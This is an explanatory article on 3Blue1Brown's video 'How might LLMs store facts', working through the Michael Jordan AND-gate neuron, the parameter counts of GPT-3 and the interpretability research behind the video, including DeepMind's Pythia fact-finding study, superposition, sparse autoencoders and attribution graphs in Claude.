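# 3Blue1Brown's "How might LLMs store facts": the Michael Jordan example, superposition and the research behind them

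## The video and its example of a stored fact

"How might LLMs store facts" is a video of about 23 minutes on the inner workings of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Grant Sanderson published it on 31 August 2024 on 3Blue1Brown, an educational YouTube channel about mathematics. If a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", then some of its billions of adjustable numbers link Jordan to basketball. Sanderson explains what that link could look like as arithmetic.

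*How might LLMs store facts* opens with a study of athletes and their sports that Google DeepMind researchers posted in December 2023. Sanderson credits a conversation with one of them, Neel Nanda, for the layout of the lesson. The video is chapter 7 of a series on deep learning that began in October 2017, according to 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* page, with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Chapters 5 and 6, released in April 2024, explain the transformer, the design behind LLMs, and attention, one of its two main parts. Chapter 7 covers the other part. Justin Sun adapted the lesson as a text with the same title (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), which stays close to the video but corrects an error in a short Python demonstration near the end.

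### From text to vectors

A transformer of this kind takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so "cleverest" may split into three tokens. Sanderson takes all his model sizes from GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its first step replaces each token with an embedding vector, a list of 12,288 numbers. This step is little more than a table lookup, so apart from some information about position, "Jordan" gets the same list in a sentence about basketball as in one about the river.

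Such a list also describes an arrow in a space of 12,288 dimensions. This geometric picture is useful because training tends to give some directions in that space a meaning. For example, adding the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" to the vector for "uncle" gives a result very close to "aunt". The method is sometimes less accurate. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, report that in the small word-vector model behind their pictures, "queen" was some way from the result of the same calculation starting with "king".

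The dot product measures how far a vector points along a direction. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The result is positive when the vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them. Sanderson subtracted the vector for "cat" from the vector for "cats" to get a candidate for a plural direction. Plural nouns had consistently higher dot products with this direction than singular nouns did, and the dot products for "one", "two", "three" and "four" increased in that order.

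After the lookup, the vectors pass through 96 layers in GPT-3, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. As Sanderson and Sun (2024) explain in *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, the block computes two shorter vectors for each token, a query and a key. When one token's query has a large dot product with another token's key, information from the second token flows into the vector of the first. In GPT models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Sanderson places the fact in the MLP, which processes each token's vector separately.

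### A neuron for Michael Jordan

Sanderson assumes that the space contains a direction M for the first name Michael, a direction J for the last name Jordan and a direction B for basketball, all nearly perpendicular. He also assumes that a vector E has a dot product of 1 with M if it stands for someone called Michael and zero or less otherwise, and likewise for J. Since "Michael Jordan" spans two tokens, an earlier attention block must also have put both names on one vector. That has to be the vector for "Jordan", because "Michael" comes first and cannot receive information from a later token.

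The MLP begins by multiplying E by a large matrix. This amounts to taking the dot product of E with every row of the matrix in turn. It then adds a fixed number, the bias, to each result. Let the first row be M + J and its bias −1. Dot products distribute over sums, so the first result is M·E + J·E − 1. Next comes the ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The number that leaves the ReLU is a neuron:

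neuron = ReLU(M·E + J·E − 1)

Sanderson tests the idea on the swimmer Michael Phelps and on an Alexis Jordan. Adding an Alexis Phelps, who has neither name, completes the set:

| Name on the vector E | M·E | J·E | M·E + J·E − 1 | Neuron (after ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Phelps | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

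The neuron is active, meaning positive, only for the full name. Engineers call this an AND gate.

Without the ReLU, no choice of row and bias could do the same. Suppose each person's vector is the sum of a first-name vector and a last-name vector. Michael Jordan and Alexis Phelps then have the same four names between them as Michael Phelps and Alexis Jordan. A linear step adds a fixed amount for each name and the bias once per person, so its outputs for the two pairs must have the same total. If Michael Phelps, Alexis Jordan and Alexis Phelps all yield zero, Michael Jordan must too. A second matrix would not help, since two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. The ReLU breaks the equality by raising the −1 of Alexis Phelps to 0 and leaving the other three values unchanged.

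The MLP then multiplies the list of neurons by a second matrix, which brings the list back to 12,288 numbers. Each neuron scales its own column of this matrix, and the MLP adds up the scaled columns. Let the first column be B. The first neuron is 1 for Michael Jordan, so it contributes B, and 0 for the other three, so it contributes nothing. The block then adds its output to the incoming vector, so E becomes E + B, which encodes Michael, Jordan and basketball together. The column can hold more than one association. Sanderson suggests the Chicago Bulls and the number 23, which would make the column the sum of three directions.

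Stored this way, the fact can be recalled only from the name to the sport. A vector that encodes basketball but neither name leaves the neuron at zero, so this row and column cannot recover the name. The model also has not produced its answer yet, because the basketball direction is in the vector for "Jordan", while the model predicts the next word from the vector of the last token, which is "of" in the example sentence. A later attention block would have to move the information there, a step Sanderson does not cover.

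The values in the table are also cleaner than a trained network is likely to supply. If M and J have length one and stand at 85 degrees to each other instead of 90, their dot product is 0.087. A vector that combines M with an unrelated surname then gives 1 + 0.087 − 1 = 0.087 where the table has 0, so the neuron would add a little of the basketball direction to the vector for Michael Phelps. A bias of −1.09 would prevent this. A bigger problem is that a vector with M·E = 2 and J·E = 0 would make the neuron output 1, exactly as for Michael Jordan. Sanderson mentions dot products above one but sets them aside for simplicity. The normalisation step between blocks, which the lesson also skips, limits the overall length of a vector but does not fix how much of that length lies along M.

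Instead of the ReLU, many models use the GELU, a smoother function that Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. It multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is at most x. With the row and bias above, Michael Jordan would score 0.84 instead of 1, Michael Phelps and Alexis Jordan would stay at 0, and Alexis Phelps would score −0.16. The neuron would therefore subtract a little of the basketball direction from every vector with neither name. Larger weights nearly eliminate these differences. With a row of 4(M + J), a bias of −4 and a column of B/4, the neuron adds the same amount of B as it would under the ReLU, to within 0.0001. Sanderson's choice of the ReLU therefore simplifies the explanation without changing what the block can do.

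### How many numbers this takes

In GPT-3 the first matrix of each MLP has 49,152 rows, four times the length of an embedding vector, and each row holds 12,288 numbers. That makes 49,152 × 12,288, or about 604 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The second matrix has the same size with rows and columns exchanged. One block thus holds about 1.2 billion parameters, and 96 blocks hold about 116 billion. Sanderson had counted the other parts of the model in the two earlier chapters, and the sum comes out at the advertised 175 billion:

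| Part of GPT-3 | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Table of embedding vectors | 0.6 billion | 0.4% |
| Attention, 96 blocks | 58.0 billion | 33% |
| MLPs, 96 blocks | 116.0 billion | 66% |
| Final step from vectors to token probabilities | 0.6 billion | 0.4% |
| Total | 175.2 billion | |

The biases in the MLPs add only about 6 million parameters. The MLPs hold two thirds of the model's parameters, and Sanderson offers one idea of their purpose, which is to provide extra capacity for storing facts. The parameter count alone doesn't establish this, because the parameters could have many other uses.

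In the Michael Jordan example, one neuron needs a row, a bias and a column, which total 24,577 parameters in GPT-3. The model has 49,152 neurons in each of 96 blocks, about 4.7 million in all. If every neuron served one person or thing, as in the example, the model could hold associations for at most 4.7 million of them, and no neurons would be left for grammar, style or anything else an MLP might do.

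### Where Sanderson stops short

Sanderson calls the construction a "toy example" and promises to show only how a block "could, at least in principle," store a fact. Two parts of it hold for any MLP of this form, and Sanderson calls them "just mathematical facts". A neuron's value depends on how well the incoming vector lines up with one row, and an active neuron adds a multiple of one column. What a trained model's rows and columns contain is an empirical question, and Sanderson says the evidence suggests that single neurons "very rarely represent a single clean feature like Michael Jordan".

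A feature is a property of the text that a model represents, such as "the first name is Michael", and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the vector space. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. If it holds inside the MLP, a combination of active neurons would represent the name Michael Jordan, and those neurons would also help represent other features. The limit of 4.7 million would then no longer apply, but a researcher could not find the fact by looking for a single neuron. Sanderson presents superposition as a hypothesis and links to Anthropic's research on it.

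The example also leaves out how training would produce the parameters it uses. Sanderson asks viewers to imagine that the model has learned a row equal to M + J, a bias of −1 and a column equal to B. He said the next chapter would cover training, including the cost function (which scores a model's predictions during training), fine-tuning with human feedback, and scaling laws (regular patterns in how performance improves with size). He warned that it "might be a while".

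3Blue1Brown has since explained the cost function used in training, but has not yet added the full chapter on training to the sequence. In November 2024 the channel released "Large Language Models explained briefly", a light introduction for newcomers. In April 2026 Grant Sanderson turned to cross-entropy, the cost function that developers use to pre-train language models. His newsletter post *Reinventing Entropy* recounts how that plan grew within two months into a three-part series on information theory, although cross-entropy takes up just one line of code in training. The first part, Sanderson's *Reinventing Entropy* (2026), appeared on 7 June and covers how far language can be compressed. The second, Sanderson's *But what is Cross-Entropy?* (2026), followed on 16 July. It derives cross-entropy from the number of bits needed to compress data with a wrong model of the probabilities, then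 covers a few uses in machine learning. The 3Blue1Brown site places this second part directly after chapter 7 and follows it with a guest video by Welch Labs on AI images and videos.

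## The Google DeepMind study of athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding* (2023), the study at the start of the video, is a series of five posts by Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. They wanted to explain, neuron by neuron, how a real language model gets from an athlete's name to the right sport. They expected to find superposition, partly because training rewards a model for every extra fact it memorises, so its facts probably outnumber its neurons. The model also usually needs a combination of names to identify the sport, since many other people share each name.

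The team used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, because it was the smallest that could do the task for many athletes. Each prompt contained one solved example, followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The example was about golf, a neutral choice because the athletes all played baseball, basketball or American football. From several thousand names in Wikidata, the team kept the 1,500 for whom Pythia gave the right sport a probability above 50%. If Pythia had stored no sport for 1,000 athletes and picked one of the three at random for each, about 333 picks would be right. The 50% threshold makes such lucky guesses rarer, but some may have passed.

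### From name to sport in Pythia

The researchers worked backwards from the answer. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. For each head and each MLP, they replaced the output at the last token with the output for an athlete in another sport, then measured how much this one change affected the prediction. Only a few components had a large effect. The heads among them drew mostly on the vector of the athlete's last name, so that vector must already have contained the sport. One head in layer 16 mattered most, partly because other important heads use its output.

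The team then replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a simple linear read-out, which they built from that head's weights. Next they removed the text before the name, and they switched off attention from layer 2 onwards by fixing its output at an average value. Accuracy held up well:

| Version of the model | Athletes with the right sport |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 100%, because of the filter |
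| Linear read-out in place of everything from layer 16 | 98% |
| The same read-out, applied after layer 6 | about 90% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2, read-out after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, with more MLP layers | up to 94% |

The reduced circuit broadly matches Sanderson's example. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the last name's vector, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and later attention heads carry it to the end of the sentence, the step Sanderson leaves out. For athletes with two-token names, the researchers could replace the input to layer 2 with the sum of a first-name vector and a last-name vector, with a modest loss of accuracy. Sanderson's assumptions about what enters the MLP therefore hold up well in Pythia, better than his account of what happens inside it.

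### Testing the AND gate

In the third post, the Google DeepMind team says the simplest way to combine two names is with a single neuron that acts as an AND gate, as in the video. One such neuron per athlete would involve no superposition, so they tested a richer version, which they call single-step detokenization (detokenization means combining separate tokens into a single concept). In this version, many neurons each compute an AND directly from the raw names, and athletes share neurons. The neurons for an athlete supply every known fact about that person at once, as Sanderson's single neuron can.

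If every neuron works from the raw names, no MLP needs the results of an earlier one. To test this, the researchers cut the connections between pairs of MLP layers by replacing one layer's contribution to the other's input with its average. Performance dropped significantly, especially for connections that started at layer 2. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because layer 2 might just double the last name's vector every time. Later layers would then depend on the doubling without using any real intermediate result.

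The next test used nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia predicts correctly, including his sport, the state where he went to college, his draft year and his role in *Space Jam*. The team fixed each neuron in layers 2 to 6 at its average value, one at a time, and recorded how the probability of each correct answer changed. Under single-step detokenization, a neuron that matters for one fact should matter for the other eight too. The effects on different facts barely correlated, except between 1984 (the draft) and 1992 (the Olympics), perhaps because both answers are years. This is evidence against a shared set of neurons that supplies everything about Jordan, though the test covers only one person and other neurons may compensate when one is fixed.

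The closest comparison with the video uses a measure that the team calls non-linear excess. For a neuron with value N, it is:

excess = N(Michael Jordan) − N(other Jordans) − N(other Michaels) + N(neither name)

The excess is zero for a quantity that only adds separate contributions from the two names, and positive for an AND. In Sanderson's example, the four values before the ReLU are 1, 0, 0 and −1, which give an excess of 0. After the ReLU they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give an excess of 1, so the whole AND arises inside that one neuron. For the Pythia neurons that feed the main read-out head, the researchers calculated how much of each neuron's excess arose at its own activation function. The median was about 23%. Most of the excess was already in the neuron's input, so earlier MLPs had begun to combine the names.

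The calculation involved many subjective choices about which neurons to include and how to average them, and the authors warn against relying on it too heavily. Some of the neurons only amplify a sport that an earlier layer has found, so they would score low in any case. Even so, these neurons don't fit the video's picture, in which one step does everything.

### Hash and lookup

Under the team's other hypothesis, early MLPs turn each full name into a code that is nearly perpendicular to the code of every other name, much as a hash function turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs. Later MLPs then look up the sport that belongs to the code. Separate codes for full names would avoid a problem with adding up evidence from the first and last names. A neuron that adds this evidence and fires for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire for a Michael Duncan or a Tim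 Jordan, because both pairs contain the same four names.

The strong form of the hypothesis is false. It implies that nobody could read the sport from the vectors during the hashing stage, but a probe, a simple classifier trained to do this, improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Pure hashing would also treat known and unknown names alike, but the MLPs produced larger outputs for known ones. The results still allow a weaker form. When the researchers compared Jordan and Duncan, and other pairs, with their swapped counterparts, most MLP outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to losing the additive structure of the names. The researchers think hashing may be part of the mechanism, though they concede that this version is extremely hard to falsify.

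They did find one neuron with a recognisable function, in layer 5. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89.3% of the time (its ROC AUC). Fixing its activation at the average raised the model's prediction error (its loss) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so Pythia does use it. The neuron partly amplifies baseball information that is already there, but its ROC AUC was still 83% after the team removed that part of its input. It isn't specific to baseball, since in other texts it also responded to "External" in "External links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". Even Pythia's clearest example therefore responds to a group of athletes and some unrelated text, rather than only to one person such as Michael Jordan.

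### Why the researchers stopped

The researchers concluded that the lookup is spread across several MLP layers, and they could not trace it to particular neurons or even to one layer. After six to seven months of full-time work in total, they gave up on a complete explanation. They recommended treating the early MLPs as a lookup table that turns a name of several tokens into a vector encoding the person's known attributes, and studying how later layers use that vector.

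In the fourth post, the Google DeepMind team argues that memorisation may offer little to interpret. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for does not help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's. By contrast, edges help in recognising many images, so a researcher can hope to find neurons that detect them. When no general property helps, the best description of a neuron's value may be a list of outputs, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. I find this argument only half convincing, because using one AND gate per athlete would also be pure memorisation but would be easy to interpret.

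Still, nothing in the task pushes training towards such a tidy solution. The researchers also note that athletes are not a pure case, since some last names alone hint at a sport.

Because the five layers contain about 50,000 neurons and the study covered only 1,500 facts, many different explanations could fit the data. The same neurons are presumably also involved in many facts that the team didn't test. In a later review, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and saw little follow-up work, but still ranked the circuit analysis among the most trustworthy on factual recall. Nanda also counted the study's appearance in a 3Blue1Brown video as part of its impact.

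### Do facts live in the MLPs?

Sanderson and Sun report one general conclusion from the study, that facts "seem to be stored" in the MLPs. The athlete results partly support this, because the lookup still mostly worked without attention from layer 2 onwards. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues had already described MLP layers as key-value memories, in which a row of the first matrix detects a pattern and the matching column of the second supplies the content. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then proposed a sequence in which MLPs add facts to the subject's vector, the requested relation reaches the last token, and attention heads extract the answer. The DeepMind team largely confirmed this sequence for athletes.

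Much of the early evidence came from editing models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's vectors so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored internal vectors from an undisturbed run to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, at the subject's last token. Their editing method, ROME, changes the second matrix of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. Edits worked best in about the same places, and they took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

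Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had recalled correctly. If edits work by changing a fact where it is stored, they should succeed best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and the tracing result added only 0.1 percentage points. An edit can therefore override a fact without changing where the model stores it. This removes one argument for storage in the MLPs, though it doesn't show that the facts are stored elsewhere.

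Attention also does more than move the answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied Pythia 2.8B with a small, handwritten set of facts. Some heads extract "basketball" from Michael Jordan's vector even when the prompt is about his country. Others respond to "plays the sport of" and raise the probability of many sports, whoever the athlete is. MLPs at the last token do much the same. The right answer becomes the most likely because these contributions add up on it. Because the DeepMind study compared only three sports with one another, it could not show how the model comes to favor sports over other kinds of answers.

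The study also offers a partial explanation for the "reversal curse", the tendency of models that have learned "A is B" to fail on "B is A". A lookup from A to B, as in Sanderson's example, can't be used to get from B to A.

The roles of attention and MLP layers may also differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the usual reliance on early MLPs in GPT and Llama models, but early attention appeared to contribute more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The evidence is mixed, since disrupting those attention layers hardly reduced the effect in one test, while completely blocking their output reduced it in another. The main comparison also used small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and only 100 facts.

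Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 2,000 prompts each. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's vectors through only some of the layers and gave the skipped layers the vectors of another person, such as Bill Gates. They then looked for a smallest set of layers that still produced "German". These sets averaged 5.9 layers in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding as a layer. In over 80% of cases, a different and usually deeper set of layers also worked.

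The authors call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They suggest that editing and tracing disagree because an edit may succeed at any step the computation needs, wherever the fact is stored. However, their experiments treat each layer as a whole. The results are therefore evidence against a single storage place, but they don't settle how much MLPs and attention each contribute. It is unclear whether a model uses the alternative routes when nobody interferes with it.

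On current evidence, "facts live in the MLPs" is a fair summary of where much of the lookup happens in several model families, but it is little help in locating any particular fact.

### MLPs built to store facts

Other research constructs MLPs that store facts by design. One construction, in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), is close to Sanderson's. It gives each possible pair of a subject and an answer three neurons of its own. The MLP can then recover any one of subject, relation and answer from the other two, so an MLP can store a fact in both directions if it uses extra neurons. For 1,500 athletes and three sports, the formula gives 13,500 neurons, which is more than a Pythia MLP layer contains.

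Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, store facts without giving any neuron a meaning. In the simplest version, the weights that produce the neurons are random, and each neuron is the product of two linear results instead of the output of a ReLU. Every stored name i still produces its own pattern of neuron values, hᵢ. To store the answer vᵢ, the construction adds a multiple of vᵢ to every column of the second matrix, in proportion to that neuron's value in the pattern. When name i comes in again, the output is:

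output = (hᵢ·hᵢ) vᵢ + the sum of (hⱼ·hᵢ) vⱼ over all other facts j

The first term is the right answer, and the sum is interference from the other facts. Interference stays small if the patterns are nearly perpendicular and there are not too many facts. Every neuron is involved in every fact, so there is no single Michael Jordan neuron to find. Each column also mixes answers from all the stored facts, so removing one neuron could affect two facts about the same person quite differently. Low correlations like those in Pythia would be unsurprising in such a network, even within a single layer. The DeepMind test of nine facts is therefore evidence against shared AND gates, but not against every form of single-step storage.

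Beckmann (2026) argues in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* that if a direction across many neurons represents Michael Jordan, the second matrix still turns that direction into an output, which can include basketball. The retrieval half of Sanderson's explanation can therefore hold under superposition, although Beckmann supports this with a conceptual argument, not an experiment.

A constructed MLP also has to work inside a transformer, where attention supplies a slightly inexact version of the stored name. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built MLPs with 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction, but found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP holds and how well a transformer can use it. Garcia and colleagues trace the difficulty to how far the right answer outscores the others, since a small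 margin can be overturned by the errors from attention. When the construction fitted its weights to the data, a one-layer transformer could retrieve the facts using at most three times as many parameters as with an ordinarily trained MLP.

This setting allows cleaner editing because the whole MLP can be replaced. In an artificial task about books and their authors, Garcia and colleagues swapped in an MLP that stored a revised set of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, the model scored 0.999 on a combined measure of whether the edits were correct, other facts stayed the same and answers to paraphrases were consistent. The best existing method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.550. These replacement MLPs came from ordinary training, but constructed ones also stayed above 0.98. The swap works because the model has one layer and is designed to keep all these facts in one MLP. In Pythia, at least five MLP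 layers share the lookup and also do other work, so there is no single part to replace.

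## Anthropic's research on superposition

Superposition was already a familiar hypothesis when the Google DeepMind team looked for it in Pythia. Fifteen months earlier, Elhage, Hume and colleagues had produced it in networks small enough to understand completely (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their paper and Anthropic's 2023 follow-up on sparse autoencoders are the background to the last part of Sanderson's video.

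### Why rare features can overlap

The toy network receives a list x of n features and has to reproduce it after squeezing it through m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list, and the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged expands it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

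Training adjusts W and the biases b to bring x′ as close as possible to x, and errors on important features count for more. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network keeps depends on how rarely they are active. If all five are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network does no better by keeping more features than it has dimensions, however rare the features are.

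The reason is easiest to see with two features and one dimension. The network can drop one feature, or it can store both as +1 and −1 on the same line. If only one feature is active, the ReLU sets the other output to zero and the reconstruction is perfect. If both are active, they partly cancel and both outputs are too low. When each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, both are active in only p² of cases. For two equally important features, the average squared error is p²/3 with opposite directions, and p/3 − p²/4 if the network drops one feature and always outputs its average value instead.

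| Share of the time each feature is active | Error if the network drops one | Error if it stores both as opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Overlap is better when the features are active less than 57% of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size and found that they do switch abruptly between strategies as the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature change.

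In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength adds 0.31 to the output for each neighbour (if the directions have length one). The ReLU does not remove this error because it is positive. A negative bias can push the error below zero before the ReLU is applied, but it also weakens real signals.

"Toy Models of Superposition" warns that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The researchers chose the toy features themselves and mostly made them independent. In real text, "Jordan" follows "Michael" more often than it would by chance, and features that tend to occur together interfere more often than the p² expected for independent features.

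### Interference at the Michael Jordan gate

Sanderson's Michael Jordan neuron involves the same trade-off. If M and J are 85 degrees apart, their overlap of 0.087 already makes the neuron respond slightly to other Michaels. Suppose that a direction P for the name Phelps overlaps just as much with both of them. If the vector for Michael Phelps is M + P, the neuron receives:

(M + J)·(M + P) − 1 = 1 + 3 × 0.087 − 1 = 0.26

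The three overlaps are between M and P, J and M, and J and P. Together they add about a quarter of the basketball direction to the vector for a swimmer. A bias of −1.3 silences the neuron for Phelps but also weakens its response to Jordan:

| Vector entering the MLP | Neuron with bias −1 | Neuron with bias −1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| Michael Phelps | 0.26 | 0 |
| Michael Phelps and one more feature that overlaps by 0.087 with both M and J | 0.44 | 0.14 |

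The weaker response to Jordan is easy to fix, since a column of 1.14B instead of B would again add about one full unit of basketball. Additional features are harder to handle. Each one can add up to 0.17, so the new bias already fails in the last row. In practice some overlaps are negative and cancel others, but the gate works reliably only if few interfering features are active at once, so superposition depends on features rarely being active.

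### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

To find features in superposition, researchers have to identify the right combinations of neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this on a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the neuron values recorded for 8 billion tokens.

The autoencoder turns each list x of 512 neuron values into a longer list of feature values fᵢ, using a matrix, a bias and a ReLU. It then rebuilds x by adding up learned directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its feature value, and a constant b. Training minimises:

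average of ‖x − (b + Σ fᵢdᵢ)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term is needed because many combinations of 4,096 feature values could produce the same 512 numbers. It favours combinations with few active features, which makes sense if the real features are rarely active.

The researchers tried autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features and focused on one with 4,096. Of these features, 168 were never active in 100 million tokens and 292 were almost never active, which left 3,636. One of them responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so nobody would have found this feature by looking at neurons one at a time.

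Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored weak and strong activity separately, on a scale that went up to 14, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not even guess what the neuron represented. When the researchers replaced the neuron values with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to its predictions.

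Ratings from a single member of the team are weak evidence. Claude's automated ratings were also higher for features than for neurons, but the median was even higher for features from a network with shuffled weights. Many of those features respond to just one token, which makes them easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing. Jermyn, however, rated them below the trained network's features.

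The number of features is also partly the researcher's choice. The autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. The one with 4,096 had three, and a larger one had many more. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are really made of features or features are only a convenient description.

### Michael Jordan in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. However, a list of features does not show how a model computes one feature from another. For example, an autoencoder might find the basketball direction in the vector for "Jordan" without showing which weights put it there.

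In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for the MLPs in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This replacement, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, imitates what the MLPs compute instead of only re-expressing their activity. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raise or lower which others. They then tested the graph by changing features in Claude itself.

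Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked to say in one word which sport Michael Jordan plays. The graph contains two routes to this answer. Features related to Michael Jordan promote basketball, and the word "sport" in the question promotes the names of sports in general. Chughtai and colleagues had already found that contributions add up in a similar way in Pythia.

The researchers also tested the model with an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it generated an apology for being unable to find a record of such a person.

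According to the graph, declining is the default. Features that are active in any conversation with a user switch on a group of "can't answer" features, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, the features for this known person activate "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal. The team tested this explanation by changing the features:

| Question about | Change | Result |
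|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" | Claude names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan | Suppress "known answer" | Claude sometimes replies with words such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | Activate "unknown name" | Claude does not decline |

The last result contradicts the simple explanation. The other changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

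The refusal can also fail without any intervention. Claude wrongly attributed a paper to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and strongly suppressing them made Claude decline to answer. At least in this case, recognising a person is therefore a separate step from recalling a fact about them. In Sanderson's example, the same neuron detects the name and supplies the fact.

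The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases are among those successes. The replacement model reproduces Claude imperfectly, and it takes the attention patterns as given without explaining them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words.

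The Michael Jordan result supports Sanderson's general idea that a representation of the person promotes the sport. It does not show which matrix rows and columns do this, because the links in the graph connect features of the replacement model. Some indirect links may not exist in Claude. The researchers therefore rely most on interventions that change Claude's answers.

### Doubts about the features

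Also in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published discouraging results for sparse autoencoders. The team included all four people who wrote *Fact Finding*. They tested whether the extracted features help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The test data included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data.

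An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on this new data. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoder on chat conversations closed about half the gap. Linear probes also got worse when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original vectors, so the reconstruction had probably lost relevant information.

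The features did help the DeepMind team find misleading patterns in its training data. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results on such tasks with simpler methods. The DeepMind team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not call them useless.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that even a perfect decomposition might not help a probe generalise. On this view, the experiment tests whether a classifier benefits from using few concepts, not whether the autoencoder has found the right ones. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but one this large suggests the autoencoder missed the relevant concept. The team had also based its decision on several other failures.

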